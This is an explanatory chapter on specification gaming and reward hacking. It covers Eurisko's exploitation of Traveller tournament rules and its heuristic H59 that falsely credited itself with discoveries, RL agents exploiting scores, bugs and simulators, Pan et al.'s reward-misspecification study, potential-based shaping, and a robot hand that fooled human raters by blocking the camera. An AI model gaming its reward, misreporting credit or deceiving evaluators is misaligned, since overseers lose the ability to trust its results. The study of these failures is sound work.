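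The network calculated the coordinates of its moves with an exponential function, so modest numbers inside the network could produce enormous coordinates (the exponential of 20 is about 485 million). Through evolution, it came to open with an extremely distant move, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match. The story was published two decades later, but Miikkulainen co-wrote the collection in which it appeared.

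Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", though on an infinite board a distant square is arguably as legal as a near one. A forfeit counted as a win, so the evolved player met its objective of winning matches without getting any closer to five in a row. The method did not have to represent memory or crashes, because the opponents' software was part of the environment. Against an opponent that stored only the occupied squares, the opening move would have added one entry to a list and wasted a turn.

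## Eurisko and the tournament that changed its rules

The evolved noughts-and-crosses player won because its opponents' software had a weakness. Sixteen years earlier, a program called Eurisko had helped to win a different tournament by exploiting weaknesses in the rules, which the organisers then rewrote.

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb in whatever subject he described to it. In 1981 he described a wargame to it, and over the July 4 weekend he took a fleet of imaginary spaceships to a national tournament in San Mateo, California. The fleet won, although Lenat had never played the game or watched anyone play it. Most of what is known about how the fleet won comes from his own paper, *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983).

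### A trillion credits to spend

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, a fleet-battle version of the science-fiction role-playing game Traveller. Its publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, gave each entrant an imaginary budget of a trillion credits and well over a hundred pages of rules for spending it. Entrants designed individual ships, trading armour against agility, fuel and weapons, then combined them into a fleet of up to 100. The tournament was single-elimination, with six rounds.

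Designing a ship involves about 50 choices, most with around ten options, so there are roughly 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship. The publisher had analysed the game with linear programming, a standard method for getting the most out of a limited budget, and concluded that the best fleet had about 20 enormous ships. Most entrants brought similar fleets. Players had few decisions left to make once the battle began, and the better-designed fleet usually won.

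### How Eurisko designed a fleet

Eurisko stored each concept as a "unit", a form with named slots. Lenat typed in 146 units for the game, including Armor, Agility, Missile and FleetBattle. He created the unit for the energy gun on 4 June 1981. It had slots for the type of weapon, what the gun needed to hit a target and how much it was worth to a ship on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The gun's worth started at 500 and had dropped to 100 after dozens of simulated battles, because a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless.

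The program's rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics, were units too, so Eurisko could create and modify them just as it could any other unit.

Lenat gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with moderate armour and one huge gun. Eurisko then changed the number of ships, their size or their weapons, discarded any fleet that broke the game's rules, and simulated a battle between two of the remaining fleets. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes of computing. The program then listed the differences between the winning and losing fleets and proposed several general design rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these design rules against its records of earlier battles. If more than one survived this check, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them.

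Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved, gave them a somewhat lower worth and tried a very different fleet. Its changes were random at first, but the surviving rules increasingly determined which changes it tried. It learned that more ships, smaller ships and more armour were all better.

Eurisko could arrive at a useful rule for the wrong reason. Energy guns can't fire at long range, and the program concluded from their poor results that a weapon with this limitation was probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was good advice, although the main problem with energy guns was the armour.

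By the time Lenat wrote the paper, Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours on the game, running overnight on one or more Xerox computers. It fought about 10,000 simulated battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which is based partly on an interview with Lenat. Each morning Lenat read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the unusual designs and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught mistakes that would have wasted a lot of time. Nobody else was in a position to check his estimate.

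### Ninety-six ships against twenty

The winning fleet had 96 ships. *HG Starships* (Munn, Clark and colleagues, 1995), an exchange of messages between Traveller players, reproduces the full list from a players' magazine. Seventy-five of the ships were identical. They were slow and very heavily armoured, and they relied on many small missiles instead of one big gun. Their hulls were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap to build, according to *Note to Self* (Hobby Pages, 2025), a hobbyist's notes on the tournament.

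One of Eurisko's heuristics was that the right choice in this game is nearly always near, but not at, an extreme. The main warship had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum, and the fleet had 96 ships out of a maximum of 100.

Lenat gives the approximate course of a typical battle against a conventional fleet.

| Point in the battle | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
| --- | --- | --- |
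| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After one exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After two | 70 | 11 |
| After four | 46 | 1 |

A fifth exchange finished off the last enemy ship. In the first exchange, each of the opponent's ships sank about 0.75 of Eurisko's, while each of Eurisko's sank about 0.05, so an opposing ship was about 14 times as deadly. Eurisko's fleet still won because a larger fleet fires more shots and takes longer to destroy, which gives it more time to fire. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a later discussion among players, Pete attributes the win to Lanchester's law, a classic model of attrition. The law's usual form accounts for both effects by squaring the ratio of fleet sizes. Eurisko had 4.8 times as many ships, and 4.8 squared is about 23, which is more than the opponent's 14-fold advantage per ship.

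Johnson reports the same totals for the first battle of the tournament, which seems to have been the only one fought to the end. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned before firing a shot. Later opponents gave up after one or two exchanges, and the opponent in the final gave up without fighting.

### Three loopholes

The rules for casualties contained an odd piece of arithmetic. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the number of people on board fell to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100 and a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship at full strength. With a crew of exactly 99, the same hit would have left 10. (The published list gives the main warship a crew of 131, but a hit would have reduced that to 100 as well.)

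In a draft of proposed rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, tournament organizer Doug Housman explained how the game's dice rules could make a ship impossible to hit (Housman, 1982). Players rolled two dice to see whether a shot hit, and adjusted the result for things like the target's size and agility. For some targets, the total adjustment was so large that even a 12 would miss.

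In one of Eurisko's simulated battles, an otherwise terrible fleet included a tiny, unarmoured and extremely agile lifeboat. The other side destroyed everything else but could not hit the lifeboat in round after round, so it could never complete its victory. Eurisko turned this accidental discovery into a design rule that every fleet should include such a ship.

A more general heuristic then prompted a search for something that could destroy an unhittable ship, in case an opponent had the same idea. The result was a ship with no armour, the slowest possible engines, the largest possible computer and one enormous accelerator gun. Players usually ignored that gun because its beam glanced off armour, but it was very easy to aim. Almost any normal warship could have destroyed this ship quickly. Lenat was a little disappointed that no opponent brought an unhittable ship.

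The unhittable ship that the program had found was most useful in combination with the repair rules. Fleets fought from a front line, and players could move damaged ships back to a reserve line for repair. In the final, Lenat met a fleet much like his own, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. He told his opponent that if he started to lose, he would leave only the unhittable ship in front, withdraw and repair everything else, and then begin the battle again. He could do this as many times as he liked, and let a battle run to its end only when he was winning. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

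Whether this was specification gaming depends on whose intention counts. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and wrote that he had no ambition to break new ground in real warfare. Eurisko achieved what he wanted, just as Libratus achieved what its designers wanted by making unusual bets at poker. The organisers wanted a contest between plausible space navies, and their rules were only a proxy for that. Lenat called the program's findings unrealistic loopholes that the game's designers had not foreseen.

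Players still argue about whether the 1981 fleet was legal. Several think the judges should have disqualified it because its ships met the requirement for long-distance travel only by carrying extra fuel in detachable tanks. Kenneth Hagler, a player who took part in the same exchange as Munn and colleagues, pointed out that an enemy could shoot off the tanks, retreat to a safe distance and wait thirty days for the whole fleet to run out of fuel. That flaw would be disastrous in a long campaign, but it did not matter in a tournament, where nobody had to get home. The rules that year required the fleet to be capable of the journey and did not forbid the tanks, so the fleet appears to have been legal.

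### Did the program force the changes?

According to Lenat, the tournament's directors were chagrined that such a bizarre fleet had won, and they changed the rules to remove the oddities that Eurisko had found. For example, he says, they banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost useless.

Housman's draft, dated 4 February 1982, supports part of this. He complains that "Rocks", not the sleek warships many people had expected, had won the first year's tournaments. He proposes that a roll of 12 should always hit a fighter, and that tournaments should drop the repair rules. He also wants to stop designers from using weapons as padding. Under the existing rules, a hit on a ship's only battery of some weapon lowered the battery's rating by just one step, so one weak laser could absorb several hits that might otherwise have damaged something useful. Most of Eurisko's ships carried a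 single laser for this purpose.

However, the draft never names Eurisko or Lenat, and it gives other reasons for the changes. Housman wanted to remove repairs because their rules were clumsy and let ships recover unrealistically fast. He was bothered most by missiles, which weighed nothing and never ran out. Some games had passed 400 turns without a conclusion, and one had reached 550 rounds. These are very unlikely to have been Lenat's games in San Mateo, most of which lasted a few minutes. Housman also objected to players using robots to get round the limit on pilots, a trick that Lenat doesn't mention. None of the fifteen proposals changes the rule about crew hits.

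The runner-up, who did not use Eurisko, had also arrived at a fleet of many small, heavily armoured ships, though in a less extreme form. According to Hobby Pages, this fleet would probably have beaten all the conventional ones as well. The same notes list two other national tournaments in 1981, whose winners reportedly had conventional fleets. That is hard to reconcile with Housman's remark about rocks, unless he was thinking mainly of San Mateo or of smaller events.

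The organisers would probably have had to deal with missiles, rocks and padding even if Lenat had not entered, because other players were already giving them reasons to act. Eurisko's win probably made the organisers act sooner. Its clearest contribution was to combine the unhittable ship with repairs. The runner-up had not done this, and it decided the final.

### A new set of rules and a second win

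Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules for 1982 only about a week before the tournament. He may have had some idea of what was coming, though, because the surviving copy of Housman's draft is dated five months before the tournament and comes from Lenat's own Stanford files. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reports finding these files in a public archive in 2023, after Lenat's death. Housman was only proposing the changes at that point, and said he would use them in official play once they had been adopted.

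A week would not have been enough to design a fleet from scratch. The new rules made many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still worked. Its preference for near-extremes quickly led it to a ship with practically no defence. Most ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, whereas those of 1981 had been slow and heavily armoured. Experienced players jeered at the new fleet, partly because it still had no large weapons even though the new rules had made them much cheaper. The fleet won, and the opponent in the final again resigned without firing a shot.

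The new rules had closed one set of loopholes and opened another, which is a general difficulty with patches. Banning repairs removes a particular exploit, but any change to prices, weapons or damage also alters which of the remaining designs are good. A program that can simulate thousands of battles can look for the new best designs before human players have time to learn them. Patches can also interact in ways that the rule-writers miss. One commenter on Housman's draft worried that a proposed rule about concentrated fire would let a player hide a huge warship between two fighters.

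The organisers planned more changes for 1983, including a ban on droppable fuel tanks, and Lenat ended his account of the tournaments by looking forward to the challenge. However, he did not compete again. He later told Johnson that the organisers had basically asked him not to, and had said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won.

Derek Wildstar, another player in the 1995 exchange, argued that it would have been better for the publisher to publicise the winning designs, so that other players could study them and build fleets to beat them. He also wanted more room for manoeuvre in the battles, so that a skilled commander could win with average ships. Either change would have made the contest depend less on finding the single best fleet in advance.

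### What happened in 1982?

The well-known story that Eurisko sank its own ships comes from Gladwell (2009), in the *New Yorker* article *How David Beats Goliath*. Gladwell quotes Lenat as saying that the 1982 rules made the whole fleet's agility important, and that any damaged Eurisko ship would sink itself to bring that agility back up. Neither Lenat's 1983 paper, written within months of the tournament, nor Johnson's article mentions this.

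Gladwell's version of the 1981 fleet also conflicts with the earlier evidence. He quotes Lenat describing small ships with powerful weapons, "absolutely no defense and no mobility", which sank as soon as anything hit them. The ships on the published list were slow, but they had very heavy armour. Lenat, speaking almost thirty years later, seems to have combined the slow ships of 1981 with the unarmoured ships of 1982. Gladwell also writes that Eurisko ran on a hundred computers for ten hours a night for about a month, which would be around 30,000 hours, not 1,300. He says Lenat gave it no advice, although Lenat had claimed 60% of the credit.

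*Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, another discussion among players, quotes a *Technology Review* article that makes the opposite mistake. The article says Eurisko won in 1981 by outmanoeuvring its rivals with agile little spacecraft. That description fits the 1982 fleet. In the 1981 fleet, it fits only the few unhittable ships, which never fought.

The story about the sinking ships may still be true. A player in the discussion that Pete started objected that the published rules didn't cover scuttling a ship. But Housman's draft proposed letting players abandon damaged ships, which would then no longer count, and according to a comment on the same draft, only ships in the fighting and reserve lines should affect the fleet's agility. If the final rules included both ideas, abandoning a slow, damaged ship would have made the fleet more agile, just as Lenat remembered. Pete suggests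 that players would have wanted this because the more agile fleet could more often choose the range at which to fight. Pete and Hobby Pages both looked for a list of the 1982 ships and couldn't find one. Without that list or the final rules, the 1983 description of fast, unarmoured ships is the most reliable part of the story, and Lenat's recollection of the self-sinking is plausible but unconfirmed.

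### Readable designs that still surprised people

Eurisko's fleet, like the Tetris pause, was surprising even though the system was not opaque. Anyone who knew the game could read the designs. Each ship was a line of ratings for armour, agility and weapons, and the program wrote its heuristics in terms of named concepts such as these. Experienced players still laughed at the fleet before it beat them, and the game's publisher had calculated that something quite different was best.

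Even in hindsight, the fleet's success could be hard to explain. In 1995 Hagler had the complete list of ships and knew that the fleet had won. He went through the list class by class, criticised the poor agility and the many feeble weapons, and then asked how the fleet could have succeeded. Hans Rancke, another player, suggested that the feeble weapons were a kind of armour, because the defender could choose which of them a hit would destroy. Each rating was easy to understand by itself, but it was hard to see how it would interact with a rule about damage elsewhere in the books.

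Readability still helped people who did the arithmetic. Lenat's second opponent worked out from the two fleets that he would lose, and resigned. An expert can often predict what a readable design will do by asking the right question about it, but must find that question without help from the design.

The result may also have depended more on the game than on the program. The online post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that the game was vulnerable to anyone who could simulate a lot of battles, and proposes testing this by using ordinary machine learning to design a winning fleet. If that worked, Eurisko's heuristics would look less special, but it would be even clearer that the people who know a published set of rules best can miss strategies it allows. The original program is available again, and White_Flame reports that another enthusiast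 has run the recovered code almost unchanged, but this falls far short of reproducing the winning fleet.

### The heuristic that claimed credit

Eurisko's heuristics could create and change other heuristics, and some of the new ones were harmful. One was a rule to delete every heuristic that Eurisko had created. That rule happened to be among the first it deleted, which solved the problem.

Another was much harder to deal with. Each heuristic had a worth, which was supposed to reflect how useful it had been, and the program recorded which heuristic had discovered what. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited and examined it closely, but they couldn't see what was so good about it. After monitoring it, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added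 its own name to the list of discoverers.

In this case, Lenat clearly wanted heuristics that made discoveries, and he used recorded discoveries as the proxy. H59 raised its score without discovering anything. In the terms that Everitt and colleagues later used for reward tampering, it changed the inputs to the calculation but not the calculation itself.

Eurisko could exploit the tournament's rules but could not edit them. Its heuristics did, however, have full access to its own code. If Lenat had added a check for falsely assigned credit, a new heuristic could have altered the check. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify.

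## Exploits of scoring and physics in trained agents

Lenat could read the heuristic that credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries. By the late 2010s, researchers were finding similar exploits in neural networks, which have no comparably readable rules, so they usually discovered an exploit by watching the trained agent play. In the best-known cases, from 2016 to 2019, agents exploited a scoring system, a bug in a game, the physics of a simulator, and a simulator that was itself a neural network.

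### The boat that kept circling

In CoastRunners, the boat race mentioned earlier, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained a reinforcement learning agent on the game with the score as its reward, as they describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had assumed that a high score would mean good racing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

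The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared a little while after it hit them. It turned in a large circle, timed so that it hit each target just as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course in the normal way. (Clark and Amodei do not name the learning algorithm or give the raw scores.)

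A bonus for finishing would not necessarily have helped. Suppose that the lagoon yields 10 points every 20 steps, and that finishing takes 200 steps, earns a bonus of 100 and ends the game. These numbers are invented. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth

10 × (0.99²⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰ + 0.99⁶⁰ + …) = 10 × 0.99²⁰/(1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 45,

while the bonus is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13. The bonus would have to exceed about 335 before finishing became the better policy.

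A discount factor closer to 1 makes the problem worse here, even though it shrinks a distant bonus less.

| Discount factor | Value of circling forever | Value of a bonus of 100 at step 200 | Bonus needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 5.6 | 0.0035 | about 159,000 |
| 0.99 | 45 | 13 | about 335 |
| 0.999 | 495 | 82 | about 604 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the bonus worth about six times as much and the loop eleven times as much. The loop gains more because its rewards continue indefinitely.

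The calculation also assumes no targets on the way to the finish. If the course also offered 10 points every 20 steps, both routes would earn the same until step 200, and any bonus above 45 would be enough. The position of the targets therefore matters as much as the size of the bonus. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a track without a lagoon.

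They also describe a later case in *NetHack*, a dungeon game in which the player has to bring an amulet back to the surface. Success is very rare, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

### A bug worth nearly a million points

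In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it with a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s. The method starts with a network of about 1.7 million random weights. In each round, it makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and lets each copy play one game. The next network is a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies. The researchers let each game continue through all of the player's lives so that an agent could learn strategies spanning several lives.

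One agent learned to collect some points and then stop trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, and it repeated the cycle. The game was working normally, so this was an exploit of the scoring, like the deaths in *Road Runner*.

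Another agent found a bug. It completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and his colleagues did not know, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out.

The agent could not do this reliably. The researchers tested it in 30 games with slightly different openings, and it scored low in 22. It averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two networks trained for as long with the same method averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Each copy played only one game per round, so selection could favour weights that had triggered the bug once and might not do so again.

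Chrabaszcz and colleagues also used the game's raw score, whereas DQN had counted every gain as +1. They suggest this made their agents focus on the largest rewards, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In *Alien*, for example, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appear, to collect points for eliminating them, but it could not tell when the invincibility ran out. Rescaling a score changes which exploits are worth finding.

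Bugs can also lie in the software that connects a game to the learning program. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about experiments in *StarCraft II* in which the agents' rewards kept rising, so the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run outside the area in which the learning program controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting, then took over the units. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

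### Surfing on boxes

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and neither team was scored. At each step after that, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps. They learned by playing against each other, using proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

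After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers believed this would be the last stage.

However, after 380 million games in total, the seekers had found another way in. They brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter. The simulator let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held it moved the box too. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted chasing and fort-building but not box-riding, and OpenAI's account mentions strategies that "we did not know our environment supported".

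The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter. This stopped the exploit without any change to the simulator, though hiders playing alone or in pairs often did not have time to lock everything.

The researchers had to deal with other exploits themselves. According to Dharna and colleagues, the arena originally had no boundary, and the hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the arena and added a 10-point penalty for going too far outside. Hiders later discovered that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it.

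Box surfing is a less obvious case of specification gaming than the lagoon loop, because the seekers did find the hiders, as they were supposed to. It counts as gaming only because the designers also wanted the arena to behave roughly like the physical world. Baker and colleagues list it among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should rule out. In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect food, and the team expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This strategy did not depend on faulty physics, and Baker's team, by contrast, presented it as further evidence that competition produces complex behaviour.

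Krakovna and colleagues argue that exploits of this kind can also occur outside simulators, even though real physics has no bugs, because they stem from false assumptions about how the environment works, and designers can make those about the real world too. Dharna and colleagues retell an older experiment that supports this argument. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used evolution to design an electronic circuit that should produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They removed the capacitors that would normally set the frequency. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that it wasn't oscillating stably. It had become a radio receiver, which used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. It scored well because the scoring function checked the output for only two milliseconds at a time, and the radio signals were stable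 for that long.

### Fireballs that vanished

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a version of the shooting game *Doom* inside a neural network's imitation of it. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved if the agent's average score over 100 games is above 750.

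The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second took the current numbers and the player's action and learned to predict whether the player would die and how likely various next sets of numbers were. Together, the two networks could then imitate the game. The researchers used an evolutionary method to train a very small controller, with 1,088 weights, to survive in this imitation, and then tested it in the real game.

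In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. The real game has no equivalent. The second network had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely reached. The controller also received that network's internal state as an input, which made it easier to find movements that caused wrong predictions.

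Ha and Schmidhuber used a setting called the temperature to adjust how randomly the network chose among possible continuations. They trained controllers at five temperatures and compared their average scores.

| Temperature | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

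At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in the imitation but slightly worse in the real game than a player that moved at random, which averaged 210. With so little randomness, the imitation monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Its high score there therefore didn't come from making fireballs vanish, and it had nothing to learn from.

More randomness made the imitation harder to exploit, but at 1.30 it was too difficult for the agent to learn well. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best setting because, judging by scores in the imitation alone, they would have chosen 0.10.

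### More capable agents, worse results

In the *Doom* experiment, a higher score on the proxy often meant a worse result on the intended goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether this gap is wider for more capable agents. They used four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, the Atari game *River Raid* and blood glucose control in type 1 diabetes. For each one, they wrote a true reward to represent the intended goal and one or more flawed proxies. They then trained agents on the proxies and measured how well the agents did on the true reward.

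They measured capability mainly by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward with larger networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Sudden fall |
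| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No fall |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
| *River Raid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| *River Raid* | Penalises shooting | No fall |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Fall, but not a sudden one |

The traffic simulation shows how a sudden fall can happen. The agent controlled some of the cars trying to join a busy road, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the main road could keep going at full speed. But the people in the stopped cars never got anywhere, so the average commute became much longer. The smaller networks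 could also have stopped their cars, but they didn't find that policy. A designer who tested only those networks would have seen the proxy and the commute improve together and had no warning.

Pan and colleagues also found that longer training in *River Raid* first raised the true reward and later lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it with the same proxy. In the traffic simulation, agents with finer control over acceleration did worse on the true reward but scored about the same on the proxy. More testing for infection gave the epidemic agent better information but tended to lower the true reward slightly.

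Two of the five failures depend on debatable choices of true reward. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. The researchers counted this as a failure because restrictions without visible signs of infection might be unpopular. In the glucose simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. The true reward was the cost to a patient who might have trouble paying, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Many doctors would say the larger networks did better. The three traffic results are easier to accept as failures, but they all come from one simulator.

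Greater capability did not always make results worse. When the proxy reward penalised shooting in *River Raid*, larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and earned more points. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock kept running, which is similar to pausing Tetris to avoid losing.

A designer who checks that the proxy and the true reward are correlated can still miss the problem. Pan and his colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 runs of the same agent and found that it was positive in most cases, even where the true reward had fallen. This can happen because, among runs of one epidemic policy, those with fewer infections tend to do better on both measures. Such a correlation is of little use in predicting what happens when training replaces the policy with a different one.

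In *Correlated Proxies* (later version 2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan turn this observation into a definition. They start with a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy visits. Reward hacking means that an agent trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. This sets a clearer threshold than Pan's comparison of small and large networks, because a large network could do worse than a small one and still improve on human drivers. Even with this stricter test, Laidlaw's team found reward hacking in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control. Unlike Pan's team, they report that the correlation broke down under training, but the two teams measured different things, since Laidlaw's compared the rewards for individual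 actions.

### Extra rewards that a loop cannot collect

Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that is meant to make a task easier to learn. The danger of such rewards was already known from work in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward indefinitely.

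The following year, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a kind of shaping that avoids this, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as the distance covered along the course. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Apart from the discount factor γ, this pays the agent for gaining potential and charges it the same amount for losing it. Over a path through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the discounted extra rewards add up to

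[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the agent continues forever, γⁿ shrinks to zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains as long as the potentials stay within some limit. The same is true if the game ends and the designer gives the final situation a potential of zero. The extra rewards therefore add the same constant to the return of every policy that starts from s₀, so they cannot change which policy is best.

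Suppose a boat circles three points with potentials of 0, 10 and 20, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The first two moves give rewards of 9.9 and 9.8, and the move back to the start gives a reward of −20. The discounted total is 9.9 + 9.702 − 19.602 = 0. If the designer had rewarded only the increases in potential, the boat would have gained reward on every lap.

A boat can get reward by circling if the potentials are negative. With a potential of −100 everywhere except at the finish, each step of circling gives +1, for a discounted total of 100 if the boat circles forever. A boat that goes to the finish gets the same total, because its last move gives it the rest of the 100.

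In CoastRunners, the potential could be 10 points for each target currently down. The boat would gain about 10 points for hitting a target and lose them when the target reappeared.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. Wiewiora later showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, shaping with a potential has the same effect as using the potential as the learner's first estimate of how good each situation is. Sutton and Barto recommend a similar use of initial estimates in place of extra rewards.

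Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the best policy under the original reward stays the best. If the original reward is the CoastRunners score, circling is still the best policy however much of this shaping is added. The designer first has to write a reward for racing and can then use the targets as a potential. Advice can also be hard to express as a potential. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler extra rewards without this guarantee.

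### Letting people judge

Clark and Amodei suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to use such feedback. People watch pairs of short video clips of an agent and choose the better one in each pair. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the predicted reward. People can use this method to teach tasks that they can recognise but cannot easily define.

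An agent trained on human ratings learns to produce behaviour that looks right to the raters. In one task, a simulated hand had to grasp an object, and the raters saw it from a single camera. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth.

The raters mistook a hand in front of a ball for a grasp because the two looked the same in the clip, not because they were careless. The project's instructions for other simulated robots sensibly told raters to consider only events that they "actually witness in the clip", but following this advice would not have helped them tell the difference. Better cues help only if somebody notices the raters' mistakes.

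The reward model can also make errors even when the human feedback is accurate. Pan and colleagues mention 2018 experiments on three Atari games in which researchers stopped updating the reward model but kept training the agent. Eventually the predicted score was high while the actual score was low. Krakovna and colleagues point out that further feedback can correct such errors, so people have to monitor the agent for as long as it is learning.

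Clark and Amodei also proposed training agents to imitate people. Since the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, an imitator would too. But imitation alone is unlikely to make an agent better than the people it copies.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to let the agent pursue the proxy but watch for, or penalise, departures from a trusted policy. Pan and colleagues tried watching for them. They took a smaller network that behaved acceptably and built detectors that compared its actions with those of other agents, to flag agents that did badly on the true reward. They measured how often each detector would rate a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and each detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

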